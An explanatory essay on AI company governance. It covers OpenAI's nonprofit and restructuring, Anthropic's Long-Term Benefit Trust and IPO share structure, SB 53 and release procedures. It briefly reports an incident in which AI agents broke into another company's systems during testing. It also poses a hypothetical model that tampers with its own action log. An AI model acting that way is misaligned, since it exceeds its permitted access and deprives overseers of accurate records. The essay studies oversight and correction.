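# Can the organisational structure of AI companies secure responsible behaviour, or only make failures visible?

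## Two claims about structure: securing good conduct and revealing failures

A company's organisational structure is the lasting arrangement of its ownership, voting rights, boards, committees, rules and reporting lines. Most companies use a standard legal structure, but those that build the most capable AI models have experimented more. OpenAI put its business under the control of a nonprofit. Anthropic gave a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company the right to elect some of its directors. Several developers now have safety committees and publish rules on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

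People defend these arrangements with two claims, and often switch between them. The ambitious claim is that structure secures responsible conduct, so that a well-structured company behaves well even when it has a financial incentive not to. The modest claim is that failures will happen anyway, but structure helps people notice, report and correct them.

The two claims need different evidence. A company that shelves a profitable model because its own committee objected supports the more ambitious claim, that structure can secure good conduct. If a company releases a faulty model, hears of the fault from a junior tester within a day and withdraws it, its structure has not secured good conduct but has worked fairly well at revealing a failure.

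### What a frontier developer decides, and who decides it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines the term more precisely, by computing power, and covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

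An AI company makes its important decisions at three stages. In training, it chooses whether to start a run, how large to make it and which tasks to train on. In internal use, its staff and automated agents work with the model, often well before any customer sees it. At release, it lets outsiders use the model, either through a service it can switch off or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which nobody can recall once people have copied them.

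Decisions made before a model's release also matter. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke into parts of another company's systems, arose during training and testing, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. California's law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore run thousands of agents on a model internally without deploying it, so the legislature had to add separate duties for extensive internal use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, somebody has already chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

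A company's board of directors oversees its managers and can replace the chief executive. In an ordinary Delaware company, the directors' ultimate purpose is to create value for shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, which is also for-profit, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A safety committee is a smaller group of directors or managers that reviews risks. Some committees can only advise, while others have stop authority, the power to halt training, use or release. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

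### Three strengths of "securing"

The more optimistic view is that a company's structure, incentives, culture and decision-making shape how it handles risk in practice. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is a fair example of this view. It includes a case for governing whole organisations as well as single models, but warns that such governance can decay into formal compliance. How far it could secure good conduct depends on what "secure" means.

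Securing good conduct, in the strongest sense, means ruling out misconduct. This is sometimes possible for a single act. If publishing a model's weights requires two cryptographic keys, held by two people who do not answer to each other, neither can publish the weights alone. Ruling out misconduct in general requires much more. Someone whom nobody can overrule or replace must have the power to stop the company, know what is going on, and judge it correctly. Structure can provide the power and the protection, and it can help with the knowledge, but it cannot ensure correct judgement, since even a committee with every formal power can misread a test result in good faith.

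In a weaker sense, structure secures good conduct if it makes misconduct less likely. Most defenders probably mean this when pressed, but the claim is hard to test. A single scandal, or a single year without one, is too little evidence to settle it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, they differ in much besides structure, and no one can observe how the same company would have behaved under a different board.

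Structure can also make misconduct harmful to the company itself. The company can still behave badly, but it then faces a fine, a lawsuit, resignations or the loss of customers. Securing good conduct in this sense depends on the modest claim that structure can reveal failures, because a failure must be found before anyone can penalise it.

The public benefit corporation shows how much these strengths can differ within one legal form. Directors "shall" balance the three interests, which seems to rule out neglect of the public, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter treats their duties in such a decision as satisfied if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and avoid a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the outsiders named in the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only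 if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report that shareholders sued a committee of directors over a financing deal that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even when they sell control, and cannot simply seek the best price. It dismissed the claims because the statute protected the directors. The shareholders' main complaint was about money, so the case leaves open how a court would treat directors who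 ignored the public purpose altogether. Still, it seems fairly clear that the legal form gives directors about as much freedom to put profit ahead of safety as to do the opposite. It rules out very little, though it may make good conduct more likely if the directors already want it.

### Visible to whom, how soon, and with what power

The more modest claim, that structure can make failures visible, also needs to be more precise, since a failure can be visible in ways that help nobody. Here, a failure is visible if someone who can act on it learns of it in time to do so. A structure can fall short of this if nobody learns of the failure, if only people who cannot act learn of it, or if those who can act learn of it too late.

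A failure can be visible to some people and hidden from others. An engineer may see something that the board never hears about, and a regulator may know what the public does not. Under SB 53, for example, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption may well be sensible, since a report can describe a weakness that others could exploit, but it makes the agency the main audience. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no one organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, so a fault that looks like a fluke at one company may become recognisable only when somebody compares reports from several.

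Failures may also come to light slowly. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes a year to notice a failure can still report it on time.

Discussions of transparency most often leave out power. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing, publishing or recommending a halt as control. By their definition, control exists when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action in time to change the outcome, and must answer for it if they fail to. From the theory of public accountability they borrow a distinction between answerability, which is the duty to explain a decision, and accountability, which exists only if the explanation can lead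 to something such as a repair, an institutional change or a sanction. A company could name the person responsible for every release and still have only answerability, if nothing can change as a result of that record.

### The chain from failure to correction

Suppose that a model under test tampers with the log of its own actions. Several things have to happen before anyone's conduct changes.

The first step is detection, in which a person or a monitoring program finds the gap in the log and identifies it as important. In escalation, the person who noticed the gap passes the warning to someone who can decide what to do. In disclosure, the company gives information to people outside it, by choice or because the law requires it. Outside checking follows, in which a regulator or an outside evaluator (a person or body not employed by the developer) determines whether the company's account is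 true and complete. The last step is the response, in which somebody with authority orders a halt, a repair or a new rule. From here on, "correction" means a change of conduct that follows a discovered failure.

A chain of this kind fails more often than intuition suggests. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for AI companies. Each percentage is the chance that a link works given that the earlier ones did, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain works.

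| Illustrative case | Calculation | Share of failures corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five links, each at 90% | 0.9^5 | 59% |
| Four links at 90%, one at 30% | 0.9^4 × 0.3 | 20% |
| Four perfect links, one at 30% | 1^4 × 0.3 | 30% |
| Four links at 90%, one at 30% with a backup route that works half the time | 0.9^4 × 0.65 | 43% |
| Internal route only: detection, escalation and response at 90% | 0.9^3 | 73% |

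If five links each work 90% of the time, together they correct about 59% of failures. To correct 90%, each would have to work about 98% of the time. If one link works only 30% of the time and the others stay at 90%, the total falls to about 20%, and perfecting the other four raises it only to 30%. So a company can publish excellent reports and invite excellent evaluators, yet gain little if its engineers' warnings get no further than a manager.

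A backup route does more. If the weak link is escalation, and employees whose manager ignores a warning have an even chance of getting it through another way, that link rises from 30% to 65% (0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7) and the total more than doubles. This is the best argument for arrangements that look redundant on an organisation chart, but it holds only if the routes fail for different reasons, which is less likely when both end with the same executive.

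Companies fix many faults without telling anyone, and the internal route in the last row has fewer steps, so fewer chances to fail. This appears to favour secrecy, but the 90% for the response assumes that the people who hear the warning want to act on it. Disclosure and outside checking exist for cases where they do not, or where the company has honestly misjudged the problem.

The same arithmetic determines whether misconduct pays. Suppose breaking a safety rule earns a company $100 million, but the company loses $200 million if the failure passes through every link in the chain. If each link has a 90% chance of working, the expected loss is about $118 million, so the breach does not pay. If one link's chance drops to 30%, the expected loss falls to about $39 million and the breach becomes profitable, even though the rule and the penalty are the same.

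The strength of the real links is an empirical question, and the first finding to consider is not encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, reports that AI development lacks robust mechanisms for surfacing and learning from high-profile breakdowns, unlike safety-critical industries with structured incident reviews.

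### When the harm comes first

The table leaves out time. Correction prevents harm only if the response comes before the harm becomes irreversible. If the chain has five links that always work but take a week each, the response comes 35 days after the failure. If the failure was to publish the weights of a dangerous model, strangers will have copied them within hours, so the chain will prevent none of that harm despite its 100% success rate.

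Slow chains are a realistic worry. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in the OpenAI incident about two months passed between the first observable signs and the recognition of their significance, even inside one company with full access to its own systems. They conclude that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand. One way to do so is to settle the response in advance, as stock exchanges do by fixing the level at which trading halts so that nobody has to argue about it during a crash.

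The same test can be applied to legal deadlines. SB 53 lets a developer publish its summary of catastrophic risks "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. If the developer publishes both at once, outsiders have no time to object before the model is out. For internal use, large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Three months is a long time if the model is already running unattended.

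A correction that comes too late for one failure may still prevent the next. Much of the value of incident reporting in aviation comes from this, and it is a reason to want visibility even when harm is irreversible. The argument works best for small, frequent and similar failures. It works badly for a harm so large that there is no second case to learn from, and less well if the systems keep changing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cautions, for example, that stopping the activity at OpenAI does not demonstrate that humans will retain control over more capable agents.

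### Four positions

Four positions recur in the dispute over what structure can do, and some of them are compatible. A person can believe both that commercial pressure overrides a board and that the board's paperwork is useful to regulators.

- Structure can bind a company, provided that it shields the people charged with the public interest from the profit motive and the ordinary chain of command, as an essay in the legal publication Lawfare argued after the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board model.
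- Commercial pressure defeats structure, which is the conclusion that two former OpenAI directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, drew from their own time on the board.
- Structure works mainly by producing information, the idea behind SB 53 as Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes it: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it.
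- Information without power to act changes nothing, so the thing to look for, on the view of Rosenbacke and colleagues, is a named person who can say no and a stop that somebody has used or tested.

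## Who appoints and removes the directors

A company's charter can state a purpose, but it cannot describe good conduct in every situation the company will face. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose does not settle whether to release a model that passed its tests but behaved strangely in one of them, or how long to wait while a competitor goes ahead. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. The gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation or could write a rule for it that a court could apply.

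The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. In a company, most of that right belongs to the board, and so indirectly to whoever can appoint and remove the directors. Control of the board is therefore the most fundamental power in a company's structure. A board can rewrite a safety framework, dismiss a chief executive or dissolve a committee, and the committee has no such power over the board. Adding more rules is of limited help, because the hard cases in AI tend to be new ones that existing rules may not cover.

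Even when directors have the right to decide, they depend on the managers they oversee for most of their information and on other people to carry out their decisions.

### How a company drifts towards profit

Hart later worked with Luigi Zingales on why companies with a social purpose tend to lose it. In what they called amoral drift, a company moves towards profit because those with power over it gain from the move. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their theory and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their original theory concerns listed companies and begins with a takeover bid.

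Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $100 and each held by a different person. A bidder thinks the company would be worth $120 a share without its expensive safety testing, and offers $110. Dropping the tests would do $50 million of harm to outsiders. The shareholders are fairly decent people, who mind a dollar of harm to strangers as much as losing 50 cents themselves. A single owner would refuse the offer, because the harm would feel like a loss of $25 million and the gain would be only $10 million.

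With a million owners, the bid succeeds. Each owner gains $10 by selling, assuming the bidder can force holdouts to sell at the old price of $100. Each also knows that one share will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. If the chance that it does is one in 10 million, the harm feels like a loss of only $2.50, so every owner sells. The shareholders together gain $10 million, the bidder gains another $10 million, and outsiders lose $50 million.

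Directors who expect this can keep their jobs by dropping the tests themselves, since a bidder has nothing to gain from a company that already trades at $120. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen even without a bidder.

The example depends on ownership being widely spread. By the same calculation, a fund with 5% of the shares and a one-in-20 chance of deciding the bid would refuse it, because it would gain $500,000 and count the harm as $1.25 million. This assumes that the fund manager cares about the harm as much as the individual owners did, but clients mostly judge fund managers on returns.

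In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation may legally weigh things other than price when they sell control, but shareholders who want the money can still elect directors who will sell.

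Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to protect a company's social commitment can write it into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or entrench a board like that of a charitable foundation. All three measures take power away from scattered shareholders. Unequal votes come close to restoring the single owner in the example, who cares about the harm because they know the decision is theirs.

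### Pressure from people without votes

According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they limited their shareholders' power, because they also gave large stakes in future profits to employees, suppliers and business partners whom they could hardly replace. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both companies towards profit even if ordinary investors have no say.

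Superstakeholders hold power without votes, so no share class can remove it. An engineer can resign, a cloud provider can refuse to provide more computing power on good terms, and a partner can hire the people who leave. Such threats exist in any industry, but the chapter argues that AI start-ups are unusually exposed because they rely heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies. A board that ignores a superstakeholder may keep its legal authority over a company that no longer has the staff or computing power to do much.

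The argument is convincing about how much power these groups have, but less convincing about how they will use it. Staff can also threaten to leave because their employer is being reckless, and some of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over such concerns. Employees who own shares do have a reason to accept more risk if caution would lower the share price. How strong that reason is compared with their other motives is an empirical question, and the best-known test lasted only five days.

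### OpenAI, November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had complete formal control of the business. It owed its duties to the charity's purpose, and no investor could vote it out. Three of its six members worked at the company: Sam Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman (the president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

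On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said in a short public statement that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but late on Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.

On Monday Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI earlier that year, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Under an agreement reached by Tuesday night, Altman would return as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would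 leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

The directors clearly had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it, but people with no formal say undid the decision, much as the Harvard Law Review chapter would predict. Nobody had outvoted the board or beaten it in court, and Microsoft had no seat on it. This power gave the directors little control because they faced losing nearly all the staff if they used it.

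It is harder to say whether money drove the revolt. Employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put it at risk. But many of them also trusted Altman, and the directors gave them almost no evidence for their decision. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had prepared and explained its case. The episode is strong evidence that formal control of a board can fail to bind a company, and weaker evidence that the profit motive defeated it. It also provides little evidence about a dispute over a dangerous model, since the board's stated complaint was about candour.

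The board's defeat was only partial. Altman returned without a board seat and regained one only in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct did not require removing him.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI rebuilt its structure in October 2025 on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation kept about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. OpenAI had earlier capped investors' profits, at up to 100 times the investment for some. It replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares that have no cap, a clear move in the direction the theory of amoral drift predicts.

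Formal control of the board changed much less. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee also continued to oversee safety decisions.

The new terms also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than Delaware law, which requires directors to balance interests. The Harvard Law Review chapter, written before the terms were final, warned that conversion would give the company wide latitude to weigh its mission against its profits. The rule removes that latitude, at least for safety decisions.

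But someone has to judge which decisions are about safety. Delaying a release for another month of tests is both a safety decision and a commercial one, and so is setting the computing budget for safety research. The contract is incomplete here too, and most of the people who decide what it leaves open are the directors whom the rule is supposed to bind. Directors who believe that staying ahead of competitors serves the mission can also follow the rule exactly and still release early.

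The overlap between the two boards is a more obvious weakness. At the time of the restructuring, all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Most of the foundation's directors would therefore be voting on their own removal if the foundation considered removing the company's directors. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, but people who sit on both boards would still hold most of the foundation's votes.

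Research on foundation-owned companies, mostly European, gives some reason to worry when a foundation and its company share a board. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps to keep the profit motive from capturing the foundation. But other studies find that such companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners, which a shared board may encourage. The foundation's stake in the company also pays for its charitable work, so a decision that lowers the company's value leaves less money for that work. The directors therefore have a reason to care about the share price, even though they do not receive the money themselves.

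OpenAI's foundation therefore has a stronger legal right over the board than most owners have, but few people in a position to use it against the company's managers. The restructuring also didn't remove the pressure that decided the outcome in 2023, because employees still own shares and can still leave.

### Seven seats at Anthropic

Anthropic tried to separate the people who choose directors more completely from financial interests in the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The Trust's arrangements insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

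*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, explains its legal structure. The trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim rather than to manage property for particular people, as most trusts do. It would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain major actions by the board.

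This design addresses amoral drift quite well. The trustees vote a single special share, so they avoid the problem of a million owners who each feel that their choice makes no difference. They cannot sell that share or earn anything from it. The company can run its everyday business without them, and their influence is meant for the rare decisions where profit and the public interest conflict.

The terms changed when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, although one of those directors is subject to a special condition. Ortutay describes how the seven seats divide.

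| Seats | Who fills them | Can the other side block the choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The trust alone | No |
| Three | Shareholders, with the seven co-founders casting 50.1% of the votes | No |
| One | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | Yes, through the committee |

The committee must also consent before anyone removes the seventh director, and the founders will probably control the committee. If the board decides by simple majority, dismissing a chief executive takes four votes. The trust can appoint three directors who would vote for dismissal, but it also needs the seventh director's vote. The founders are in the same position on the other side. The deciding vote belongs to someone both sides accepted at the outset, whom the trust cannot replace without the founders' agreement. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board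 have to go to the effort of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

The founders' hold on the nominating committee is partly a by-product of the trust's own power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, explains that the trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies do not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee.

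Even a clear right to appoint a majority of directors has no effect until it is used. Before the share sale, the trust could fill four of the seven seats without anyone's consent. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that it had filled only three by early October, because a director had resigned in May and the trust had not yet appointed a successor. The other three directors were not chosen by the trust, and under the charter of the time the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore went about five months without the board majority it was entitled to appoint. The trust has also had vacancies among its own trustees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted four trustees in late October, two of whom had joined since June.

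### The founders' share

The co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from a single share that carries no right to profits. Someone who bought every ordinary share on the market would have only 49.9% and could not outvote them, so the takeover in Hart and Zingales's theory cannot succeed. According to the filing, Lichtenberg reports, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

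The founders vote the share as a group. If a majority cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, so a serious quarrel between the founders would give public investors real influence. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share disappears, according to KSL, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower to replace a whole board.

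This arrangement protects the company from impatient investors but leaves it dependent on the judgement of seven people who, unlike the trustees, have a personal financial interest in it. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. People that rich may care more about the mission or their reputations than about another billion, but no term in the charter guarantees it.

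The founders' control also changes the trust's purpose. The 2023 design set disinterested trustees against profit-seeking investors. Those investors have now lost most of their influence, so the trustees' likely opponents in any serious dispute are the founders, who run the company and know far more about its models than the trustees do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees must rely on advice and on the directors they choose.

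### Who can change the trust, and who can enforce it

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the terms were public, mainly objected that the trust could not bind stockholders if they could abolish it at will. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the trust, and outsiders could not learn how large a majority this required. Later, loops found no such override in the charter itself. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes, so loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

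Anthropic filed that agreement in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as giving staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

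If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has written into its rules something close to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive and staff together overcame the directors charged with protecting its mission. One benefit is that founders who want to override the trust must first persuade the people who build the models, who may refuse. But these employees also own ordinary shares, so the safeguard is weakest when the trust wants something that would cost everyone a great deal of money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the filed contracts that staff who leave for a competitor lose their special voting shares, which would include anyone who resigns in protest and joins another AI company.

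The opposite danger is that the trustees do not use their power. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says that outside shareholders can take the trustees to court only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power, which excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held it continuously for a year and must keep it until the case ends. KSL puts the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. If the shares that count towards the threshold make up even half of that, 10% of them would cost $75 billion. Investors who first bought in the public offering cannot qualify before November 2027.

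Individual trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but few of them would have a reason to act against a trust that was too lenient. The Harvard Law Review chapter anticipated this problem when only an outline of the terms was known. It argued that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who permit an unsafe and profitable strategy. A company whose management wants that strategy presumably wouldn't sue either, nor would founders who support it. That leaves a dissenting trustee, who would have to sue colleagues and could lose their seat at the next annual election.

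Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees would see such a problem, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October 2026 its members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and hard to intimidate, which would help a lot in a dispute with management. It is less clear whether they could tell a worrying test result from a harmless one without relying on Anthropic's staff.

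### Anthropic's own superstakeholders

Anthropic's largest suppliers also lend it money and own part of it. In the contracts Rijo examined, the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. The money Google and Amazon have promised depends on conditions such as chip deliveries and Anthropic's revenue. When Anthropic went public, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of its shares and Google about $10 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

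Suppose the trust's directors, with the seventh director's support, force a three-month delay to an important model. No supplier has a vote on this, but the delay could push revenue below the level required to release more funding. Interest would continue to accrue, adding about $945 million over the quarter if the $42 billion of notes were fully drawn. The directors would know this before they voted, and managers would remind them of it.

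Anthropic is better placed to resist than OpenAI was in 2023. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and Zinner puts its proceeds from the share sale at about $117 billion. With that much cash, it can survive a quarter's delay. A lasting change of course would be much harder, because Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

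Senior staff have a more personal stake. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), the official record of share dealings by Anthropic's chief financial officer, lists a sale of 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million. Rao had bought them that day for about $1.1 million by exercising stock options. After the sale, Rao directly held about 13 million shares and options, so a fall of $1 in the share price would cost Rao about $13 million on paper. Such holdings are ordinary for a senior executive of a successful technology company and do not show that money has swayed any decision. But they show how much the people who brief the board could lose from a delay, while the trustees who elect most of its members have no financial stake.

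The Harvard Law Review chapter concludes that a company trying to keep its mission should consider everyone it pays in equity, not only its traditional shareholders. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth is a step in this direction. Applying the idea to staff would be harder, because a company that paid its engineers less in shares would lose many of them to competitors.

Anthropic's structure constrains outside shareholders well. It gives the trust a strong voice against the founders, and perhaps a veto, but no assured majority. It does little to constrain staff and suppliers. The structure has also not yet faced a public test like OpenAI's, in which the board made a decision that the company's leaders and employees strongly opposed. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

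### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that mission guardians may be too powerful, whereas the concern so far has been that they are too weak. People who control a company without owning it lose nothing when they decide badly, and if they also choose their own successors, nobody can remove them. Such guardians may destroy much value for a cause few others share, or through poor judgement.

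When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would stay in charge of the brand's social mission and continue to choose its own members. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies. Several American states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever. The costs fell on Unilever's shareholders, who had no say over the independent board.

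The same worry applies to AI companies. Anthropic's trustees elect each other, have no money at stake and are hard to sue. If they delayed a medical breakthrough out of excessive caution, neither patients nor shareholders would have much recourse. Accountability would also be weakest if the trustees' judgement were poor, because a group that elects its own members tends to choose people who think alike.

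But guardians exist partly to do what Fried and Reiter call destroying value. A guardian who never costs the shareholders money is either very lucky or not doing the job. The share price alone cannot show whether an expensive refusal was wise or foolish, because the harm that a refusal prevents would have fallen on outsiders and never appears in the company's accounts.

Insulated control also shows little sign of ruining companies in general. Research cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter found that foundation-owned companies were relatively profitable. Lichtenberg reports finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one share class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that insulation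 helps, since investors probably let the most promising founders keep control. Most of those founders also owned a lot of stock, unlike Anthropic's trustees.

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's also failed to get its way. In June 2022 Unilever, the parent company, sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that wanted to keep selling in the territories. Unilever had taken eleven months to override the board, compared with five days at OpenAI. The board sued to stop the deal, but the two sides settled that December and the sale stood.

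## Who can stop a model, and how far written commitments bind

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it rarely decides whether to release a particular model. By the time a release could reach the directors, other people have tested the model, judged the results and usually made the decision. A company's ability to stop a dangerous model therefore depends mostly on those people and on the written rules that define their powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such rules, which leave the decision to top managers unless someone above them intervenes.

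### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability would create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

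Suppose a new model might help a novice make a known biological weapon, which would count as High. The decision then goes through five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests, for which they have fixed warning scores in advance, and report the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can first ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outside experts.
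3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

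The advisory group has no authority to stop a model. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice. The advice still has some influence, because OpenAI records it and employees can ask for a summary. An executive who overrules the group therefore knows that colleagues may find out.

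### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee has more power than the framework describes. Under terms OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI had not added this right to the framework by September 2026. The right is harder to remove than anything in the framework because OpenAI agreed to it with the attorneys general, who enforce the law.

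Altman left the committee in 2024, and it had four members when the restructuring took effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the other three members also sat on the company's board, but Kolter did not. He can attend all board meetings and see the information the board receives about safety decisions.

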